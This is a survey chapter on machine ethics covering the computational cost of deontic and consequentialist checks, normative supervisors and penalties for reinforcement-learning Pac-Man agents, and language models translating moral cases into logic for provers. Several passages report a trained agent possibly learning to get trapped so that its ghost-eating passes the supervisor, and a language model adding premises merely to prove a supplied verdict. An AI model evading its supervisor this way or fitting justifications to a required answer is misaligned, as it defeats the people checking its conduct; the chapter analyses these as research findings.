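Judging a plan by Asimov's law takes the same amount of computation, for the same reason. The law also forbids every option in the trolley cases, including doing nothing, because each option leads to a harm that some other plan would have avoided.

Checking a plan against the do-no-harm principle requires comparing it only with versions that leave out some of its actions, but a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ of these. One can show that the plan is impermissible by naming one harm and the actions whose omission would have prevented it, while showing that it is permissible requires establishing that no omission would have prevented any of the harms.

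Lindner and colleagues prove that there is no general shortcut unless NP-complete problems have one too, by encoding a logical puzzle in a plan. Each early action makes one letter true, so choosing which of them to skip sets the truth value of every letter. A later action removes a harm if these values make a given formula true, and the last action brings the harm back. If the agent skips the last action, it can avoid the harm exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete. In the printed proof, the later action adds the harm instead of removing it, which must be a mistake.

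Checking the principle against instrumental harm involves deleting effects instead of actions, and Lindner and colleagues give two examples to show why the check has to try every combination of occurrences. Suppose an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object becomes visible. If we delete the light from only one of them, the object is still visible, so we have to delete both to see that light was the means. Now suppose the agent presses a toggle switch twice. Deleting the effects of both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, so we have to delete only one to see a difference. Trying every combination improves on the counterfactual test that misjudged the allied bombings, as long as one plan contains both attacks and they produce the same fact, such as "civilians are dead".

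The other conditions of double effect are easy to check, but the last one is crude. It counts every good fact in the final state, including those the plan did not cause. If the model includes a hundred people who are safe at home, their safety can outweigh several deaths the plan causes.

Exponential running time matters little for short plans, since ten actions have only 1,024 combinations. Judging a given plan by deontology takes little computation, but finding a plan that reaches the machine's goal without any bad action is still PSPACE-complete.

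### Is deontology cheaper than consequentialism?

In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) defined a "satisfaction condition" for hedonism, deontology and consequentialism and asked how long each takes to meet. He found that hedonism takes the least time and that deontology and consequentialism are in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that both need exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the 2020 version of Lindner and colleagues' work, which found that a machine can check deontology in linear time and that utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete.

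The two studies pose different problems, however. Lindner and colleagues start from actions already labelled as good, neutral or bad. Reading ten labels takes ten steps, so the number of steps can grow exponentially only if the machine has to do more of the work itself, such as finding out which duties an action would break. The hospital robots had to work out from a code whether an action was permitted, and this kind of derivation is PSPACE-complete even in standard deontic logic.

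How much computation consequentialism takes also depends on what the designer supplies. If the designer gives the machine a short list of actions and the value of each outcome, the machine only has to pick the action with the highest value, which takes time linear in the number of actions.

Stenseke analyzes the Golden Rule, which on one reading requires an agent to check how each action would affect everyone else's preferences. With ten actions, fifty people and twenty preferences each, this takes 10,000 checks, which a computer can do almost instantly. But this estimate also leaves out some of the work, because the agent first has to learn what all fifty people prefer and how each action would affect them.

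### Rules as stored answers

Stenseke and Balkenius also compared three algorithms in a 2022 experiment. The simulated world had ten situations, each with several possible actions. Every action had a random value between −40 and +40, which the agent could learn only by trying the action. Each algorithm made 300 decisions, and Stenseke and Balkenius counted the steps it took.

| Algorithm | Method | Result |
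|---|---|---|
| ConsExplore | try every action, then compare all the recorded values at each decision | finds the best actions, slowly |
| ConsExploit | repeat the first action found to have a positive value | much faster, but settles for acceptable actions |
| ConsExploreDeo | try every action, then store the best as a rule, "in situation X, do Y" | finds the best actions with a twentieth of the steps |

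The third algorithm, ConsExploreDeo, is fast because it stores an answer that the first keeps recomputing. Stenseke and Balkenius call the stored answer a deontological rule, but it has little in common with a duty to keep promises, because its only justification is that it once gave the best result. The speedup also depends on a world that never changes. If the value of an action fell from 30 to −30, ConsExploreDeo would keep choosing it, because it never rechecks a stored rule.

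The learning stage is a bigger problem for a moral machine. ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo have to try the action worth −40 before they can learn to avoid it. Stenseke and Balkenius therefore recommend exploring only where no action has a devastating consequence. A hospital robot can't be allowed to learn that an overdose is fatal by giving one, so people would have to supply that knowledge in advance or let the robot learn it in a simulation.

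### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, uses undecidability to make a much broader objection. He argues that machines which learn their moral principles from data can't be moral agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will always reach a decision. His example is a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After the drone decides to strike an airbase, civilians gather beside the target. If its program then searches endlessly for a new decision, the drone carries out the old one and kills the civilians. To rule this out, a separate "Moral Checking Machine" would have to predict whether the drone's program will stop, and Turing proved that no machine can do this for all programs.

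Turing argued roughly as follows. Suppose a program H could always predict whether a program will stop. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every possible program, but it's still possible to prove that a particular program stops. A drone that has two options and works through a fixed list of checks for each will always finish. Even a program that might search forever will stop if its designer adds a time limit, for example by ending the search after two seconds and aborting the strike. Passamonti's drone is dangerous because it strikes when it can't decide, and a designer could have made it abort instead.

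Passamonti applies the argument to learning systems because people can't inspect the principles these systems have learned. This is a good reason to worry about what such a system will decide, but not about whether it will stop. A typical neural network computes each output in a fixed number of steps. A first-order theorem prover has no such limit, but it is one of the rule-based machines that Passamonti leaves for further study.

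He concedes that a machine may still compute many decisions, but he thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in every circumstance and in time. He also assumes that a human operator would always manage this. But people sometimes freeze, and nobody can prove in advance that an officer won't. If moral agency required such a guarantee, people would not be moral agents either.

The halting problem rules out a program that could always determine correctly whether any other program will ever reach a forbidden verdict. An auditing program could instead approve only programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, but it would then reject some safe programs too.

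A guarantee that a program will eventually stop isn't very useful. The search through the ordered plans for twenty actions is guaranteed to stop, but only after about 200 million years.

### One rule about soda cans

All the computation discussed so far is for machines that already have a description of their situation. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows how much work it can take to produce that description. His robot is in a room with several towers of soda cans, and its only moral rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody else. Checking the rule is trivial once the robot's description includes what its action will do and who owns the tower.

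The robot refuses the command to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans because its program didn't include the fact that this would knock them down. A programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If the robot can also throw and repaint things, the programmer has to foresee many more consequences. The robot will miss some of them if it has too few rules, and may spend all its time on irrelevant inferences if it has too many. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without considering all of them.

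The operator can also lie. Briggs imagines a series of improved robots:

1. The first robot believes everything, so the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green.
2. The second trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower.
3. The third stops believing the operator after any forbidden command. It is hard to fool, but an honest user who mixes up two towers can't explain the mistake to it.

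A better robot would find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the command will do and still wants the robot to carry it out. This requires reasoning about what other people believe and intend, which may include their beliefs about the robot. The computation needed grows quickly. In a method Stenseke describes, an agent that considers four models of other agents at each of four levels has to solve 256 planning problems, each PSPACE-complete. He also cites experiments in which people reasoned only about one and a half levels deep on average.

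Briggs discusses two less computationally demanding measures that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. The first lets an operator override the robot's moral check but records who did so. The robot then doesn't have to search for every possible trick, but the measure doesn't protect against an operator who doesn't mind being identified. The second is a "guilt" counter, which rises when the robot detects that it has broken a rule and makes it more cautious from then on. The robot doesn't have to find out what went wrong, so it may become cautious about the wrong things, and it does so only after the first victim has been harmed.

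### Trading something for speed

A designer can make reasoning faster by restricting the language. Stenseke reports that one version of Governatori and colleagues' defeasible deontic logic, which settles conflicts by ranking rules, runs in polynomial time. But that version applies obligation and permission only to simple statements and their negations, so a designer can't write a duty to call either a nurse or a doctor in the usual way. Restricting a model can also speed up probability calculations. If each event depends only on the one before it, a computer can work out the probability of the last event in polynomial time. When events have many interacting causes, the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Finding a good approximation is also NP-hard in general.

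Programs can also store partial results. Saptawijaya and Pereira's later systems save the sets of assumptions that explain a statement and reuse them when the same statement comes up again. This doesn't improve the worst case, because the first search still takes just as long. Storing results also takes memory, and a new fact may require the program to revise or discard them. For example, if someone locks the brake that Ian was going to use, a stored plan for saving the five may no longer work.

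Precompiled rules, which Pereira and Saptawijaya had planned for ACORDA, go further and store the final verdict. The machine can then no longer respond to details the rule leaves out, such as a lorry close behind a car that brakes for a pedestrian.

A time limit with a safe fallback works with any of these methods, but the machine never reaches the verdicts that take longest to compute, which may be correct and important.

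Under the do-no-harm principle, a single avoidable harm makes a plan impermissible, so the machine can reject the plan as soon as it finds one. If time runs out before it finds any, it has not shown that the plan is permissible and should use the fallback instead. Under double effect, the machine can check the quickest conditions first. Many bad plans will fail one of these, and the machine can spend the remaining time checking whether the other plans use a harm as a means to the goal.

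## Can logical rules govern a system that learns?

The programs described so far reason from rules that people wrote, but many robots learn their behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards or penalties. From these it learns a policy, which picks an action in each state to maximise the agent's total reward over time.

A trained policy can choose an action almost instantly, even when searching through plans would take years. But it contains no rules that people can read or dispute, and adding a prohibition may require retraining it. Several groups have therefore tried to combine learned policies with written norms.

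### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues put a theorem prover between a trained agent and its moves. The agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man, clearing a maze of food pellets while two ghosts wander. A ghost normally kills Pac-Man on contact, but after Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts are scared for a while and eating a ghost earns 200 points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts.

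The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Slightly simplified, the rules for a move north are:

```
vegan: => O(not-eat_ghost)
north: ghost_scared, ghost_near_north, O(not-eat_ghost) => O(not-north)
```

Before each move, the supervisor goes through these steps:

1. It turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts, and adds whether the ghosts are scared.
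2. The prover derives which moves are forbidden. A move counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the same cell.
3. The supervisor deletes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the best of the others.
4. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor supposes each one in turn to be obligatory. It counts the rules that then apply, subtracts the rules that are defeated, and keeps the moves with the highest score.

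Step 4 selects the least bad violation by counting rules, regardless of how much harm each violation does. A rule against killing would count no more than a rule against being late, and a programmer who wrote one prohibition as two rules would double its weight. This would be a problem in a hospital, though it hardly matters in a game with one norm.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran 1,000 games with each of several versions. The "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ghosts for points, and the "safe" policy to avoid all ghosts.

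| Policy | Norm | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| hungry | eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| safe | eat no ghosts | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.02 |
| hungry | eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |

The supervisor prevented over 97% of the hungry policy's ghost-eating without making it lose more games. The score fell mainly because ghosts are worth so many points. The prover took about a millisecond per decision on average.

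In an earlier test of 100 games, the supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts. In the later test of 1,000 games, a version of the agent that had trained for longer ate 43. According to the supervisor's logs, nearly all the violations happened when Pac-Man was caught in a corridor between two scared ghosts and had no permitted move.

The design doesn't depend on a particular prover. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor that uses answer set programming and was tested on the same variants of the game.

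### When the policy doesn't know the norms

The supervisor checks only the next move, and the policy was trained without the supervisor. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues also banned Pac-Man from the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games, even though it can win without power pellets. The policy kept selecting moves into the forbidden cells, and the next best move was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man could stay in place until a ghost ate it.

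In another test, Pac-Man had permission to eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the agent learned from the extra points and ended up more often in places where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. This would be a serious way around a supervisor, because every move would pass the check. But the evidence is thin, because the ordinary vegan agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, and the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance.

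The obvious remedy is to involve the supervisor in training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the prover to assign punishments while the agent learns in a smaller maze with one ghost. The agent has a general duty of benevolence, and further rules specify that eating the ghost breaches it. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, analyses and improves this kind of training.

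Filtering a system's moves works best for enforcing prohibitions. Fulfilling a duty to rescue someone takes a sequence of moves, which a supervisor that looks only one step ahead cannot plan.

### A rescue across a bridge

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives duties of this kind their own trained modules. Her agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river. Other people fall in by themselves and drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent derives its duties from default rules with priorities, following Horty:

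```
r1: person_on_bridge => do not push anyone in
r2: person_in_water  => rescue
```

The duty in r1 is a constraint, which usually leaves several moves open. A "shield" removes the moves that seem likely to violate the duty, and the agent continues its delivery using the remaining moves. The duty in r2 is a goal. When it applies, control passes to a neural network trained only to rescue people quickly.

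Suppose the agent is standing beside a pedestrian on the bridge while someone else is in the water.

1. Both rules apply. The rescue network picks the move "down", which would hit the pedestrian, and the shield allows every move except "down".
2. No move satisfies both duties, so the program adds the fact that the agent can't fulfil both.
3. There are now two acceptable sets of rules, one containing r1 and the other r2. The agent has no ranking yet, so it picks one at random, say r1. It moves left, which is the best remaining move for its delivery.
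4. A "moral judge" objects that the agent ought to have attempted the rescue, because there was a person in the water.
5. The agent ranks r2 above r1. In the same situation it will now move down, even though it may push the pedestrian in.

Dargasz built this system in a simulated grid, with a program acting as the judge. She trained the delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each and the network behind the shield on 30,000 random positions, followed by 100 episodes of feedback from the judge. She then placed the agent in three situations she had chosen. It waited for a pedestrian, went to help a person in the water, and put the rescue first when the duties conflicted.

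These tests show that the parts work together and that the agent learned the judge's ranking, but they can't show that the ranking is right. Dargasz defends the ranking only for a case in which nobody can tell how likely the pedestrian is to fall or how long the other person can stay afloat.

The shield's protection also depends on a learned estimate of risk. It blocks a move if the network's estimate exceeds 0.8, and it assumes that at most one move in any state is dangerous. The agent can therefore derive the right duty and still push someone into the river. Dargasz calls this part of the system "highly prototypical".

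Step 1 has a less obvious problem, because only the move that the rescue network picks counts as fulfilling the duty to rescue. Suppose two routes to the person in the water are equally short, but a pedestrian blocks one of them. If the network picks the blocked route, the program finds a conflict where none exists, and the agent may push the pedestrian into the water unnecessarily.

Inconsistent feedback could do even more damage. Suppose the judge later decides that the agent should have spared the pedestrian because the person in the water had a life jacket. The agent has no term for life jackets, so it adds a ranking of r1 above r2 and keeps the old, opposite ranking. Under Dargasz's definitions, each rule then defeats the other. The agent concludes that it has neither duty and carries on with its delivery.

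### A general rule from four cases

Dargasz's judge has to name the reason for each objection. In inductive logic programming, people only have to judge the cases, and a program searches for rules that fit their judgments. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson used this method in MedEthEx, the adviser for medical dilemmas. In one such dilemma, a patient has refused a treatment, and her carer must either accept the refusal or try again to change her mind.

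Here is a simplified version with four judged cases. Harm and lost benefit from going without treatment each range from 0 (none) to 2 (severe).

| Case | Is the refusal fully autonomous? | Harm | Lost benefit | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2 | 2 | accept |
| B | no | 1 | 0 | try again |
| C | no | 0 | 2 | try again |
| D | no | 0 | 1 | accept |

The program may use conditions about autonomy and conditions of the form "at least this much harm". It starts with the most general rule and narrows it:

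1. "Always try again" is wrong about A and D.
2. Adding "if the refusal is not fully autonomous" excludes A but not D.
3. Adding "and the harm is at least 1" excludes D and still covers B, so the program keeps this rule.
4. The rule misses C. A second search finds that "if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the lost benefit is at least 2" covers C without covering A or D.

The result is two lines long:

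```
try_again if not_fully_autonomous, harm >= 1.
try_again if not_fully_autonomous, lost_benefit >= 2.
```

This is essentially the principle that MedEthEx learned. The features allow 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases, so four judgments have determined the answers to the other fourteen. Anyone can read the rule and object to it, for instance because it requires the carer to press a frightened patient even when the harm is slight.

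What the program learns depends heavily on the conditions it may use. If these also included "the harm is exactly 1", the rule "try again if the harm is exactly 1" would cover B and exclude A and D. That rule is shorter, but a carer following it would press patients whose refusal is fully autonomous. If a patient refuses for religious reasons and the cases don't record religion, no learned rule can take those reasons into account. People still have to judge how autonomous each refusal is, which may be the hardest part of the dilemma.

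Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi proposed the same method for customer-service chatbots. Their program learns from judged answers that an answer is unethical if it contains a sensitive slogan, such as a claim to be environmentally friendly, that is irrelevant to the customer's question.

### When a prohibition becomes a price

A designer can also teach a learning agent norms by penalizing violations. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, subtract points whenever the agent breaks a norm. Rewarding compliance instead can backfire, because the agent may prolong the game to earn more points.

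The penalty has to outweigh the reward for breaking the norm. Eating a ghost earns Pac-Man 200 points, so a penalty of 150 would still leave a net gain of 50. An earlier method calculated penalties that enforce a strict ranking of norms, but it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a modest environment. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) instead searched for penalties by trial and error, testing 100 settings for each set of norms. They chose a penalty of 1,637 for eating a ghost.

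The vegan agents, trained with two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game on average, compared with about 3.7 for agents without norms. Agents using two rival methods, which plan with a hand-written model of the game, averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game.

Neufeld and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to explain why they don't give the most important norm absolute priority. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so a car that always puts avoiding collisions first would never leave the garage. They therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly improves compliance with a lesser one.

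In the hardest tests, a second norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, which conflicts with the vegan norm. The PPO agents ate about one ghost per game, as the compromise requires, and missed the deadline in 3.6% of games. The DQN agents, trained with the same penalties, which the search had tuned for PPO, missed it in 41% of games and won only 18%. The same norms and penalties can lead to very different behaviour when the learning algorithm changes.

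Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, turn norms into degrees of compliance and apply them after training. Each norm has a function that is zero or positive when an action complies and negative when it doesn't, and the size of a negative value measures how serious the violation is. A filter takes the policy's proposed action and replaces it with the action that minimises:

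(distance from the proposed action)² + η × (weighted sum of the violations)

The number η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the policy proposes that a hospital robot drive at 10 km/h where the limit is 6, and the norm has a weight of 1. For a speed u above the limit, the filter minimises (10 − u)² + η(u − 6), which gives u = 10 − η/2. If η is 4, the robot drives at 8 km/h and still breaks the limit. It obeys only if η is at least 8. But with η at 8, the filter reduces a proposal of 20 km/h only to 16, so the robot can still speed, and by more the further the proposal is above the limit.

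Batzorig and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated agents whose paths cross. Without the filter, agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that used only each agent's own norms reduced this only to 17.9%, because the danger came from the agents' combined movements. Adding norms for pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1%, and a further norm for the whole group reduced it to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4% to 91.5%.

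Degrees of compliance suit a norm about keeping one's distance, since a near miss is worse the closer it is. They would also improve on the supervisor's "least bad" score, which doesn't distinguish a slight violation from a grave one. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one norm can offset a breach of another, so enough privacy could in principle outweigh a collision. A prohibition is supposed to rule out such trade-offs. As with the weighted duties in MedEthEx, the total also doesn't show which duty the agent broke.

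The framework also keeps a running total of violations, which Batzorig and colleagues call "mechanical guilt". Their long-term goal is for its expected value to approach zero. But the total, as they define it, can never go down, so it can approach zero only if the system practically never commits a violation. That amounts to the absolute prohibition that the degrees replaced.

### Intentions that nobody can read

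Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope to add their test for double effect to systems built by others, including learned ones. They say that a system's intentions and prohibitions must be readable before anyone can check the system. Condition F1 depends on whether an action is forbidden, and F3a and F3b depend on which of its effects the agent intends.

A trained network typically provides only a number for each action, such as its expected reward or the probability of choosing it. Suppose a network controls Ian's robot on the footbridge and gives "push" the highest number. It may have learned that saving five people earns a reward, or that hitting a man does. Both could produce the same number, and a prover can't derive "the agent intends to hit the man" from that number or the thousands of weights behind it, because they aren't statements.

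The checker can't leave the intentions blank, because F3a requires an intended good effect and a system with no readable intentions would fail every time. An engineer might fix this by manually adding the intention to save the five. But F3b requires only that the prover not derive an intended harm. If the added intention is the only one available to the prover, it derives no intended harm, and the robot passes F3b even if its network has learned to seek collisions.

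The supervisor for Pac-Man solves half of this problem, because its prohibitions are written down. Its logs record each character's position during a violation, but not whether the policy steered Pac-Man into the trap to get the points. Dargasz's agent comes closer to showing an intention, because we can see that its rescue rule is in control. But the rescue network may have learned something that only looked like rescuing people in training.

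### Testing and proving

Most of the evidence about these agents comes from sample games, which can't establish that a violation never happens. Neufeld and colleagues trained twenty policies for each setting and played 10,000 games with each. In the 2022 tests, the supervised agent that had to spare blue ghosts ate none in 1,000 games. With 95% confidence, this supports only the claim that the agent eats a blue ghost in fewer than about three of every 1,000 games played in the same maze from the same starting position.

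Formal verification replaces the sample with a calculation over all possible games. The norm has to be in temporal logic, which has operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. It turns the description of a violation into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far a violation has progressed. For the norm about eating a ghost before 100 points, it tracks whether Pac-Man has eaten one yet.
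2. It combines the automaton with the trained policy and a model of how the environment responds.
3. It calculates v(s), the probability that a violation will happen starting from state s.

If the violation has already happened in s, v(s) is 1, and if none can be reached from s, v(s) is 0. Otherwise:

v(s) = sum over the possible next states s′ of (probability of s′ × v(s′))

Looking this far ahead matters because small risks add up. A robot with a 1% chance of hitting someone at each step has a 63% chance of hitting someone within a hundred steps.

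The restraining bolts use the same automata, but to assign penalties during training. Neufeld and colleagues point out that temporal logic can describe the violation of a duty but not the duty itself. The designer has to write a separate description of anything the agent must do after a violation. They did this for a rule requiring Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost, and their agents almost never broke it.

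The calculation requires an accurate model of the environment, and each added norm multiplies the number of states. Listing every state is infeasible for a policy that takes images as input.

It can be easier to prove something about the supervisor than about the network. Neufeld and colleagues argue that vegan Pac-Man lacks a permitted move only when he is between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one ghost blocking the way out. This holds whatever the policy has learned, because it depends only on the maze and which moves the supervisor allows. The argument doesn't show how often the policy will get Pac-Man trapped.

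Even this result depends on how the rules describe the game. In one test, Pac-Man and a blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the prover correctly derived that the move was permitted. The game then made the ghost scared before resolving the collision, and Pac-Man ate the ghost.

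## Can a language model supply the premises that a logic needs?

Pac-Man's supervisor gets its facts from the game, which records where every ghost is. A hospital robot would have to get many of its facts and rules from documents written for people, such as patients' notes and ethics guidelines. Until recently, someone had to translate these into formulas by hand. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written requests, can now produce a translation in seconds.

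This suggests that a language model could turn an ordinary description into formulas, and a theorem prover could then derive the verdict from them. Researchers call the translation step autoformalization. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, explains that provers are reliable and people can follow their reasoning, but they need this translation because they accept only input in a precise logical format.

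### One patient and three translations

Suppose a patient with a high fever refuses a treatment that he needs to survive. The hospital's guidelines tell staff not to treat a competent patient who refuses, but to treat a patient who needs the treatment to survive and isn't competent. Let r stand for "he refuses", n for "he needs the treatment to survive", c for "he is competent", f for "his fever has left him severely confused" and t for "the robot treats him". A good translation allows this proof:

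1. (r and c) → O(not-t), from the guidelines.
2. (n and not-c) → O(t), from the guidelines.
3. r, n and f, from the patient's notes.
4. f → not-c, from general knowledge.
5. not-c, from lines 3 and 4.
6. O(t), from lines 2, 3 and 5.

The language model writes lines 1 to 4, and the prover derives the rest. Line 4 is in neither document, so the model has to add it.

Suppose the model leaves out the patient's confusion and adds the usual presumption that an adult is competent. The prover then has c instead of f and derives O(not-t) from line 1. This proof is as valid as the first, but the patient will die if the robot acts on it.

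Misreading one "should" can also change the verdict. Suppose the notes contain the prediction "He should be awake by noon", and the model translates it as a duty, O(a), where a stands for "he is awake by noon". Suppose also that the only effective painkiller would make him sleep past noon, and that the model includes this as a general truth. In standard deontic logic, it follows that the robot has a duty not to give him the painkiller.

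### Four logics for the same cases

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested whether the choice of logic affects how well this arrangement works. Each case has premises, a verdict and an explanation meant to connect them. In their version of the refused treatment, the premises describe the patient and add that you should respect others' autonomy and that promoting others' wellbeing is good. The verdict is that you ought to treat him. The explanation is that his refusal would normally be a reason not to treat him, but he wasn't mentally competent when he refused, so only the reason to treat him remains.

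The system handles each case in four steps:

1. A language model translates the premises, explanation and verdict into the chosen logic.
2. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the syntax and whether the premises are consistent.
3. Isabelle's provers try to derive the verdict from the premises and the explanation.
4. If a step of the proof fails, the language model receives that step and revises the explanation. The cycle can repeat up to three times.

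The researchers used LogiKEy's encodings to swap logics without rebuilding the rest of the system. They compared first-order logic with standard deontic logic, system E (which ranks worlds from better to worse), and Carmo and Jones's logic of actual and ideal duties. The language models were GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model.

Their test set, BENR, has 103 cases. Of these, 47 concern bioethics, including conflicts between moral principles and 13 cases about euthanasia. The others test classical logic, common sense, default reasoning, and the relations between terms such as "obligatory" and "permitted". The table shows how often the system found an explanation that Isabelle could verify, first with GPT-4o and then with DeepSeek.

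| Logic | All 103 cases | 47 bioethics cases | 10 common-sense cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40% / 43% | 13% / 15% | 80% / 90% |
| Standard deontic logic | 78% / 77% | 77% / 68% | 50% / 70% |
| System E | 51% / 60% | 38% / 53% | 60% / 70% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 75% / 61% | 83% / 66% | 50% / 40% |

All three deontic logics did much better than first-order logic on bioethics, while first-order logic did best on common sense, though ten cases are very few. Standard deontic logic did best on the cases about "obligatory" and "permitted", scoring 92% with GPT-4o and 88% with DeepSeek, partly because "whatever is obligatory is permitted" is one of its axioms. In first-order logic, the language model has to add this as a premise.

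The more complicated deontic logics were harder to write correctly. DeepSeek made syntax errors in 19% of cases with Carmo and Jones's logic and 4% with first-order logic. But successful runs were faster with Carmo and Jones's logic, averaging about a minute or less, compared with well over a minute and a half with first-order logic.

In the case of the refused treatment, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a verified explanation. The translations into the other logics represented "is a reason for" as a predicate or a single letter, with no logical connection to any duty. With Carmo and Jones's logic, the language model wrote each reason as a conditional obligation. It then added that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous, written as O(treat | the refusal is not autonomous). Since the refusal was not autonomous, the prover could derive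 an unconditional duty to treat the patient.

The success of standard deontic logic is surprising, because many of the bioethics cases involve conflicting duties, which make everything obligatory in this logic. It may have succeeded because the translations never expressed the conflicting reasons as duties. In the refused-treatment case, the translation used the obligation operator O for the general command to respect autonomy and for the final verdict, but not for the reasons in between.

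The comparison with first-order logic is also not quite fair. The prompts for standard deontic logic asked for a single letter for each action, while those for first-order logic asked for a description of each event and its participants. Some of standard deontic logic's advantage may therefore come from its simpler formulas to prove.

### Premises that fit the verdict

The test set supplies the verdict, and the language model may revise the explanation until it implies that verdict, so the percentages in the table are not rates of correct moral judgment. With standard deontic logic, GPT-4o's first revision for the refused treatment added, roughly, that you ought to treat when the life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the reason not to treat is undercut. The model added this moral judgment because the proof needed it.

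A model could just as easily add that a refusal always takes precedence, and Isabelle would then verify the opposite verdict. Farjami and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how anyone should decide the cases, because they study what explains a decision. But anyone using such a system for advice should first give it each verdict and its opposite, and count how often it proves both.

Researchers have also tried to check the translation. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), which describes the system that Farjami and colleagues extended, uses fixed rules to turn the formulas back into English and measures how similar the result is to the original. In one example, a formula leaves out a building, so the building is missing from the English version too. The same check might catch the omission of the patient's confusion, but probably not the misread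 prediction, because O(a) would turn back into something like "he should be awake by noon".

There may also be no single correct translation, because natural language is ambiguous. For this reason, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which concerns descriptions of what software should do, aims only for *a* faithful translation. Software has the advantage that a computer can evaluate the resulting formula on the program's actual inputs and outputs. A hospital could similarly test its translated guidelines on past cases where the staff agree about the right answer.

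### Translating tax law and baggage rules

Models have more trouble translating long, real rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on American taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. The rules are legal or commercial, and each task includes all the rules it needs, so the model doesn't have to decide which norms to adopt. The model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a computer runs the program.

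Here are the percentages of correct answers on two sets of especially hard tasks, one on calculating tax and one on baggage fees.

| Model | Tax: direct answer | Tax: Prolog | Tax: Prolog after examples | Baggage: direct answer | Baggage: Prolog | Baggage: Prolog after examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
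| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |

Translating a problem into logic can greatly improve a model's answers or make them worse. Giving o3 examples of finished programs raised its score on the baggage task from 18.5% to 90.8% but lowered its score on the tax task from 44.4% to 15.2%. The tax set has only 35 cases, so those scores are uncertain by about 15 points either way. The models tested all date from 2025, and the researchers picked these tasks for their difficulty, so the scores probably understate what current models can do on ordinary cases.

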